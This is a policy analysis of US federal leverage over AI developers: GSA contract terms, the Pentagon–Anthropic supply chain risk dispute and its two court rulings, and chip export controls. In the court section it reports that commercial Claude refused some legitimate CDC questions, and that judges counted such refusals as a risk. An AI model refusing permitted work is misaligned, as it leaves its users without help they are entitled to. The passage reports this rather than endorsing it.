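The neutrality duty became stricter in June and much weaker in September. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the final version with "Hallelujah" and called the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. A vendor can promise to make an effort, but it can't sensibly promise that a model will never give a slanted answer, since people disagree about which answers are slanted.

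But GSA kept a good deal of discretion. It can run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can now suspend a model without citing a performance problem. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she didn't know exactly what the last phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to drop a vendor whose content they disliked. A developer that wants to keep the account may therefore try to guess what officials would object to, which could influence the model more than a precise requirement would.

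### Did developers change their models?

There is some evidence that AI companies reduced political bias in their models, but it doesn't show that the order was the reason. In October 2025 OpenAI published a test of political bias and reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors. Anthropic released its own test of political even-handedness a month later. Ordinary customers used the same models, so any improvement reached them too. But Anthropic said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, well before the order, and neither company credited the White House. Both also had commercial reasons to avoid alienating users on either side of politics.

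GSA's terms can also spread when other buyers copy them. Under the March draft, vendors were to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new model before withdrawing the old one, and agencies could run their own tests. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private companies borrow this structure from the final clause when they renew their contracts, but not assume they have GSA's bargaining power. It's too early to know whether many buyers will follow this one writer's advice, but large organizations often start from somebody else's contract, and they can now use GSA's.

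### What the government's business is worth

In August 2025, weeks after the order, GSA announced agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic would each offer agencies a year's access to their chatbots for $1. Google then charged 47 cents per agency, and in September xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months. A developer that lost one of these contracts would have lost almost no revenue, so the government's bargaining power can't have come from these initial payments.

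The later deals involve more than token payments. In October 2026, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic, eight months after the administration announced a government-wide ban on the company. Agencies now get a 40% discount on Claude usage charges, with no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026).

No good public total exists for what civilian agencies spend on AI models, so any comparison with developers' revenue is rough. Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. The table compares that with two generous guesses about federal demand, assuming Anthropic won all of that demand.

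| Assumption | Federal spending per year | Share of Anthropic's annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Two million civilian employees each get a licence at $30 a month | $0.72 billion | 1.1% |
| Civilian agencies spend 5% of their roughly $75 billion technology budgets on AI models | $3.75 billion | 5.6% |

Several developers would share the money. Heavy use of AI agents could increase it, but for now civilian agencies look like a minor customer.

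### Why a small customer can move a large seller

Part of the answer is reputation, since banks and hospitals might hesitate to buy a model that the government had publicly rejected as biased or unsafe. A developer that accepts $1 this year also hopes that agencies will build their work around its model and pay full price next year, and it may want defence contracts too.

GSA's terms also put pressure on developers through contractors. The federal government spends roughly $750 billion a year on contracts of all kinds, and many of its suppliers build other companies' models into their own products. Under the final clause, the main contractor must pass GSA's terms down to subcontractors that work on the model and handle government data. A developer that rejects the terms therefore risks being dropped from those suppliers' products as well as losing direct sales. But BSA, a software industry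 group, objected to the June draft, arguing that contractors can't "flow up" requirements to the developers whose models they use. A small software firm can't make OpenAI retrain a model, though pressure from a company such as Microsoft, which resells models on a huge scale, is more credible.

Whether the pressure changes the product for everyone depends on the cost of the alternatives. Suppose that staying eligible for federal business is worth V to a developer, including reputation and later contracts. Changing the model for all customers costs C, and keeping a separate government version costs S. The developer will:

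- change the model for everyone if C is less than both V and S;
- build a government version if S is less than both V and C;
- decline the business if V is less than both C and S.

C is probably low for political neutrality, and may even be negative, because many private customers also want balanced answers. C would be very high for removing safety restrictions for everyone, since criminals could use the model too, so a developer would prefer to make a separate version or forgo the sale. A condition therefore spreads most easily when it requires something other customers already want, which is also when the government's influence is hardest to prove.

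### How sellers avoid the effect

A company can refuse to sell, and technology firms raised this possibility while GSA was consulting on the clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had serious objections to the June draft, and that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw it. Even after the final revisions, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said several provisions could discourage technology companies from selling to the government. Refusal hurts agencies more than most private buyers because only a few companies make the best models.

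Separate government versions are easier to arrange. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in January 2025, and Anthropic has Claude Gov. A developer may not need to train a new model, since it can give federal users a different system prompt and different filters. Meeting a condition about tone or political content this way could be very inexpensive, and the public model would stay the same.

The easiest response is to comply on paper. The order allows this to some extent, because a vendor can keep an ideological judgment and still meet the neutrality principle by disclosing it in a system prompt, a specification or an evaluation. Merve Hickok, writing in Lawfare in March 2026, criticized the budget office's memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Disclosure has some value, since an agency that has read a system prompt can choose another product,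 but a vendor could submit documents it had already published and change nothing.

### May a condition reach other customers?

The government has wide freedom to specify what it buys, but less freedom to use a purchase to control what the seller does elsewhere. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down, as applied to American groups, a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court accepted conditions that define what a programme pays for, but not conditions that use the money to regulate speech outside the programme.

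That case was about grants, and judges might give the government more room when it buys a product for its own use. An agency would run little legal risk by requiring neutral answers from the model its employees use. But if it refused to buy from any company that sold a "woke" model to anyone else, the company would have a strong First Amendment argument, provided courts treat a model's answers as protected speech. The July 2025 order falls between these cases. It covers only the models that agencies buy, but it regulates how companies develop them. Developers can make a separate version for the government and sell whatever they like to others, which makes the order easier to defend in court but less able to change the market.

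Presidents also need authority from Congress. They usually rely on a 1949 law that lets them set policies for economical and efficient purchasing, and courts have sometimes found that an order went beyond what the law allows. In 1996 a federal appeals court struck down President Clinton's order against contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. The judges found that it tried to regulate labour relations in a way that conflicted with federal labour law. In 2021 President Biden required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid, and several courts blocked the requirement.

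Congress can go further by setting conditions on a supplier's whole business. Since August 2020, a statute has barred agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Huawei or ZTE equipment as an important part of their systems, even if they use it only for other customers. A supplier that wants federal work must remove the equipment or obtain a waiver.

The same choice arises with Chinese AI. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. According to The Record, they named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies that had adopted such models, and warned that removing them later would take years. A ban limited to contract work would let a contractor keep using a Chinese model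 for its private customers, while a ban written like the Huawei law would force it to choose between the model and its government contracts.

GSA has already taken a small step in this direction. Under its final clause, contractors need not pass the foreign-control rules down for a fully open model, one whose weights, code and training data are all public. The exemption does not cover models released with only their weights, as the leading Chinese models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, mostly are. Either version of the ban would be hard to enforce, because a company can download a model, retrain it slightly and rename it. Agencies would often have to rely on the contractor's word about where its model came from.

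## Military contracts and the supply chain risk designation

The military has been a small customer for frontier developers too. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google and xAI, a month after a similar one with OpenAI. Anthropic's two-year agreement could bring in at most about $100 million a year, roughly 2% of the company's revenue in mid-2025 and about 0.15% at its late-2026 rate. The Pentagon and Anthropic ended up in two federal courts over who decides what a model may do once an army relies on it, rather than over the money.

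### What each side needed

Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so a developer delivers a finished model, often through a cloud provider or a larger contractor, instead of opening an account for the customer. The Pentagon and the cloud provider then test the model before anyone uses it for real work. The developer also needs a security clearance. Anthropic's took 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That opinion, by Judge Rita Lin, is the fullest public account of the dispute.

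At first the Pentagon mostly influenced Anthropic, rather than the reverse. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic loosened its rules for these agencies, and by January 2026 its usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

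Replacing the models became harder as the military used them more. Contractors built Claude into their products, and an office that changes models has to test the replacement and rework whatever it built around the old one. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial chatbots, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Nextgov's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users* (2026). The Cairo Review lists military dependence among four developments that could push Washington toward tighter control, because a state that relies on a model for targeting or cyber operations will want assured access and the right to override the seller.

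### Two limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing deploying Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept an all-lawful-purposes clause. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two that had been in its military policy from the start. These banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

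Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. Better models would weaken the objection on weapons but make the surveillance problem worse.

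Both limits were only contractual. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the military usage policy and could not see how the Pentagon used the model, so it might never have known if an officer had broken the rules. The intensity of the dispute is therefore a little surprising, but a contract still matters to lawyers and commanders who intend to comply with it.

The Pentagon hardened its position on January 9, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order appeared in his memorandum under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Later that month Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and AI weapons in democracies. The disagreement was now public, though the emails between Amodei and Michael stayed polite.

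### The breakdown in February 2026

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," called the company's concerns understandable, and said that other vendors had never raised them. He ended by giving Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses or face either the supply chain risk designation or a Defense Production Act order. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

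At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

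That sentence was a far greater threat to Anthropic than the loss of its contract. Amazon and Google both sell to the Pentagon, and both supply the computing power Anthropic needs to train and run Claude. If they had obeyed Hegseth's order as written, Anthropic might have had no way to operate.

The Pentagon prepared the paperwork afterwards. Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received its notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

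### What the other developers accepted

Hours after the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two limits and had written them into the deal, and it published extracts. xAI had already agreed to allow all lawful uses on classified systems, according to press reports, and Google reportedly signed an agreement in April. None of these companies has published a full contract, so the comparison below relies on OpenAI's extracts and on news accounts of Google's terms.

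| | Anthropic's last position | OpenAI | Google (as reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most uses | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, a term OpenAI added days later after criticism | Not intended for mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | None | None where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Not intended for use without appropriate human oversight |
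| Technical control | The Pentagon runs a fixed model that Anthropic can't see or change | OpenAI runs its own safety filters in the cloud, with cleared staff involved | Google adjusts its filters at the government's request |

The companies' lists of forbidden uses are similar, but they differ importantly in who can change them. OpenAI's term on weapons depends largely on what law and Pentagon policy require, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI responded to this criticism by saying that its contract refers to the rules in force when it signed, so later changes would not loosen its limits. Google's reported wording describes an intention, and the company reportedly has no right to veto lawful operations. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if both the law and Pentagon policy permitted the use.

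In a leaked internal memo, Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's "safety layer" was "safety theater", though he had an obvious interest in thinking so. But if OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted a supplier with more technical control over a working system than Anthropic ever had. OpenAI's cloud filter can block a request during an operation, which Anthropic's contract could not do. This suggests that the Pentagon objected less to a supplier being able to interfere than to one claiming the right to refuse.

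### Two statutes

Hegseth used two laws at once, which is why there are two court cases. Congress passed Section 3252 of Title 10 in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry had left the military open to attacks through its suppliers. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 added Section 4713 of Title 41, which gives similar powers to agency heads generally.

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
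|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | The same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| What it protects | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| What officials must find | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
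| Warning to the supplier | None required by the statute, but Congress must receive an explanation | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| What it forbids | Using the supplier, directly or through a subcontractor, in those systems | Agency contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

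Neither law lets the Pentagon tell a contractor what to buy for its private business. An aircraft maker could not use Claude on a covered Pentagon system, but its accountants could use it on the company's own books. Hegseth's broader order had no basis in either law, as government lawyers eventually conceded.

Companies such as Huawei, which American officials suspect of answering to a foreign intelligence service, were an obvious target of the laws. In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions described the danger as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the use of these laws against Anthropic unprecedented.

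Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. The one in San Francisco challenged the Section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott order, and Judge Lin suspended all three on March 26. The one in Washington challenged the Section 4713 exclusion, and on April 8 a three-judge panel refused to suspend it during the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the panel as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military technology during a war.

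### San Francisco: unlawful retaliation

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026, without a trial, because the two sides did not dispute the important facts. Her 59-page opinion rests on several independent grounds.

The First Amendment forbids officials to punish someone for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's action, and the government then had to show that it would have done the same thing anyway. Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. Hegseth had complained in his post of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "arrogance". In his memorandum, Michael said the risk had grown from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an unacceptable threat, partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

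The government answered that Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract terms would have been enough for it to act. Lin did not believe this, partly because the government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract permitted. If so, accepting Hegseth's terms would not have removed the supposed danger. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

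She also found that the government had violated due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing, because officials had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without warning. Nine days earlier, the appeals court in Washington had held that the Pentagon should have heard from the Chinese sensor maker Hesai before finalizing its listing as a Chinese military company. Lin drew on that decision and saw no reason to give an American firm less protection.

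A hearing might have changed the outcome, because Michael's main fear was mistaken. He had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't reach, update or shut down a Claude model once it is deployed, and that any replacement has to pass the Pentagon's tests. The government's lawyers then argued instead that the real danger was that Anthropic might "poison" a future model before delivery. But they conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's AI, which left only the claim that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic.

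Lin held that Section 3252 covers secret sabotage by an adversary, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He never told Congress which milder measures he had considered, and Michael wrote the risk assessment although the Pentagon's rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. Anthropic lost a separate claim based on the 1952 steel seizure case because it had not shown that Trump had no constitutional authority for the ban. Lin struck down the designation and blocked the ban and the boycott on the other grounds.

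### Washington: a lawful exclusion

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the Section 4713 exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Katsas began with Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. He wrote that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Those refusals, and a disagreement over whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in an overseas military operation, left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design"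 to block functions the Pentagon considered necessary and authorized. The majority considered this the kind of risk the statute describes.

Lin had looked at the same two incidents and found little in them. The known refusals came at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial Claude blocked some of the agency's questions. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the military operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The incidents are thin evidence that Anthropic was preparing to sabotage the military, but better evidence that a model can refuse a legitimate request its maker did not foresee.

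The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but it did not accept that the advocacy caused the exclusion. Katsas, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed to the timeline. Anthropic had argued for limits since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a contract. Amodei published his essay in January, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term. Katsas viewed Hegseth's insults as incidental to a business dispute.

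Amodei refused the term and publicly criticized it in the same statement on February 26, so the timeline can't show whether the refusal or the criticism provoked Hegseth. The scale of the response is better evidence. A customer who is unhappy with a contract usually stops buying, and an order for every military contractor to drop Anthropic looks much more like punishment. But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Section 4713 exclusion, which on its own is fairly similar to a customer's decision to stop buying.

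On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to object. Reason reports that Henderson did not rule on the free speech claim because she concluded that the statute did not authorize the exclusion. Her colleagues had signalled the outcome at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Both remarks are as true of the models the Pentagon bought instead as they are of Claude.

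### How both rulings can stand

The two courts ruled on different orders under different laws. Section 4713 defines the risk as "any person" who might "manipulate" a system, which can include a stubborn American supplier more easily than the other law's "an adversary" who might "subvert" it. The courts do disagree about whether the government retaliated, but neither has authority over the other. Appeals from Lin go to the Ninth Circuit, while Congress sent Section 4713 cases directly to the D.C. Circuit.

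In practice the rulings fit together like this:

| Who wants to use Claude | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon | Free to exclude it |
| A contractor, on Pentagon work | Barred |
| The same contractor, in its private business | Allowed, because Lin blocked the boycott |
| A civilian agency | Allowed, because Lin blocked the government-wide ban |

Anthropic's court win in San Francisco did not restore its work with the Pentagon. Lin said her ruling leaves the military free to choose other suppliers and to end its contracts lawfully.

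On October 13 Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. Its petition warns that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own statements about the law indicate a narrower purpose. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, joined others in urging the court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

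Full appeals courts rarely grant such requests. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November, and the two sides do not appear to have settled. The government also appealed Lin's March injunction, but the Ninth Circuit paused that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the two appeals courts disagree about retaliation, the Supreme Court will have good reason to intervene.

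### What Anthropic lost and what it kept

Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, though the removal of its products may have been slow. The 180 days allowed for removing them ended at the start of September, but Huamani reported on September 25 that the ruling allowed the Pentagon to "continue to remove" Claude, which suggests that the work was unfinished.

The commercial damage is harder to measure. Before Lin's injunction, one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic told the court that if all the measures returned, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. Reuters reported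 that the company said the designation had already cost it billions. Lin's opinion treats the billions mainly as a forecast of losses without her injunction, which seems the safer reading.

Anthropic kept nearly all its other business. GSA, which had dropped Claude within hours of Trump's post, was expanding its agreement with the company by October. Other parts of the government never fully stopped working with Anthropic. In April, while the Pentagon's exclusion was in force, senior White House officials were discussing joint work on the company's Mythos model. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly starting to use the model.

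When Anthropic went public in November in a record stock market listing, investors had known for eight weeks that the D.C. Circuit had upheld the exclusion, so they evidently did not think losing the Pentagon mattered much to the company's future. But they were buying with Lin's ruling in place. The listing shows that Anthropic could withstand losing one customer, but not that it could have survived Hegseth's boycott, which might have taken away its computing power.

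### What other suppliers learned

A small or specialized supplier would have reason to draw a more pessimistic conclusion than Anthropic's investors did. Palantir, the data-analysis company, earns roughly half its revenue from governments, and many defence contractors earn nearly all of theirs that way. A Section 4713 exclusion could destroy such a company before a court ruled on it. Anthropic waited more than six months for the D.C. Circuit's judgment, with the exclusion in force the whole time, and then lost. Few firms could refuse the Pentagon's demands under those conditions, so the threat of exclusion is most effective against the companies that depend most on the Pentagon.

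Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without findings or process. One of them, the technology lobby CCIA, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain about their status. The associations have a financial interest in narrow rules, but they are surely right on this point. After September, a supplier that wanted to avoid trouble would have to worry about ordinary disagreements over contract terms as well as malicious code.

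The ruling may also affect how developers make models safe. The majority counted Claude's trained refusals among the reasons it saw a risk, and every leading developer's models have such refusals. If a refusal can count as manipulation, a developer that wants military business has a reason to train fewer refusals into its government models, or at least to let the Pentagon approve them. The pressure would be greatest in unusual cases, where nobody can be sure in advance what the model will do. Refusals in those cases are the most likely to annoy a commander, but they are sometimes also the most useful.

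A developer could instead keep its objections private. Lin thought the public quarrel turned a contract dispute into a designation. Her ruling protects companies that speak up, but a cautious executive will notice that OpenAI negotiated, signed a contract and kept the customer. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned the court that the measures would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. It's too early to tell whether they have.

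### The Pentagon's best argument

The strongest case for the Pentagon, which has little to do with Hegseth's posts, is that armies plan around their equipment and soldiers may die if it stops working. A missile manufacturer has no say over targets. If each supplier of a vital component could forbid some lawful uses, a commander would have to remember every company's rules during a battle, and unelected executives would share in decisions that voters entrust to the president. Thayer (2026) makes a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but says that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Katsas raised the same worry, writing of "overly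 constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

Anthropic gave the Pentagon a real reason to worry about this. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon could call them to request an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic presumably meant to be flexible, but an officer under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. A rule without exceptions would have been easier to plan around than one whose exceptions needed Anthropic's approval.

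But the argument shows only that the Pentagon should not depend on a supplier whose terms it dislikes. The Pentagon was always free to buy elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor. The government replies that ending one contract would not keep Claude out of products that other contractors sell to the military. That is a fair reason for some restriction on subcontractors, though Michael's memorandum never mentioned this concern, and Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already deal with subcontractors. The concern does not justify banning Claude from the housing finance agency or forbidding an aircraft maker to use it for payroll.

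The comparison with missiles also leaves out that manufacturers state the conditions in which their products work, and armies expect them to. Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. If that was true, a commander who ignored the limit would have been taking the operational risk that the Pentagon said it wanted to avoid. The limit on surveillance is different because Claude may be very good at surveillance. Anthropic was making a political judgment about what the law ought to forbid, and the claim that elected officials should make such judgments is stronger here. A democracy would usually settle this by having Congress write the rule, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it bought.

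## Export controls on chips and on models

The Pentagon can stop buying Claude, but under Judge Lin's ruling it can't keep Anthropic from selling to anyone else. Export control law gives the Commerce Department a power much closer to that. Its officials can send a company a private letter forbidding it to supply a product to foreigners. The ban takes effect immediately and without a hearing, and the government normally owes nothing for the lost sales. Commerce had used this power on chips and chipmaking machines for years before applying it to two AI models in June 2026.

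### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS keeps a control list that gives each sensitive item a classification number, such as 3A090 for the most advanced AI chips. Companies can send most unlisted items to most countries without a licence, but BIS can require one if it suspects a dangerous buyer or purpose.

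The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications along with BIS. For some destinations BIS announces a "presumption of denial", which means officials will reject an application unless the applicant gives them a very good reason to approve it.

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, U.S. law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in Texas who shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague on a work visa has exported it to China under the law. Lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

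BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, and the government doesn't publish it. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about its best AI chips, weeks before BIS issued a public rule, and another in April 2025 about a weaker chip it had designed for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that these letters usually concern specific customers and often come before broader public restrictions.

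Companies have strong reasons to obey export controls. Wilful violations carry fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years, compared with a maximum of one year under the Defense Production Act. Congress also exempted the controls from the usual duty to consult the public and from the ordinary route for challenging an agency in court. A company that sues has to show that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, which is much harder than showing that they made a poor decision.

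### The chip rules

The modern chip controls began on October 7, 2022, with a rule aimed mainly at China. The rule covered advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Nvidia responded with slightly slower chips for Chinese customers, and BIS tightened the limits a year later to cover those too.

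Five days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which extended chip licensing to the whole world and added the first control on model weights. The weight control applied to unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as Biden's 2023 reporting duty. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), it also covered weights trained abroad if the data centre used controlled American chips. Companies based in the United States and 18 close allies could move weights among themselves without a licence if they stored them securely.

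The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the diffusion rule, which it never enforced, but the announcement did not repeal the rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* noted in early 2026 that the rule was still part of the regulations, and it remained so until November.

Meanwhile the administration relaxed the rules for China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption of denial for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 and let officials decide each application on its merits. The bureau scores chips by multiplying their speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 15,832. The limit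 for case-by-case review is 21,000, which excludes Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000.

An exporter must also certify that an independent American laboratory will test the chips, that the sale won't delay orders from US customers, and that shipments of that chip to China won't exceed half of those to US customers. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, estimates that if Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them in the United States, China could buy 850,000. Measured by computing power, that is about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

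The day after BIS issued the rule, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of these chips. The tariff is a way to charge for exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing. The chips are made in Taiwan and have to enter the United States for the required testing, so the government can collect the money when they arrive. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists the exemptions, which include chips for American data centres, startups and research. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, the tariff is $7,500, and 850,000 chips would bring in about $6.4 billion. The revenue creates the same conflict of interest as the earlier revenue-sharing deal with Nvidia and AMD. The government may not earn much, since in January Chinese customs officials were reportedly refusing to let the H200 in.

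Chinese companies can rent American chips in other countries instead of importing them. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips for data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which is about 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though US-based companies can avoid this by reporting what they send.

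### How chip rules reach developers

These rules affect developers by determining who can get computing power and where, but they don't tell American developers what to build. Chinese developers have suffered most, and CNAS reports that they name the chip shortage as the main obstacle to their progress. American developers benefit from weaker competitors and, in principle, from a shorter queue for chips, though the second benefit is doubtful. The head of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips, described its most advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand, so it is hard to see how any exporter could honestly certify that a sale to China delays no customer in the United States.

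The rules also give officials influence over American developers' plans abroad. Data centres in the Gulf, including OpenAI's project in Abu Dhabi, need export licences for their chips. A company that needs these licences has a reason to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department, even when the two disagree about something else.

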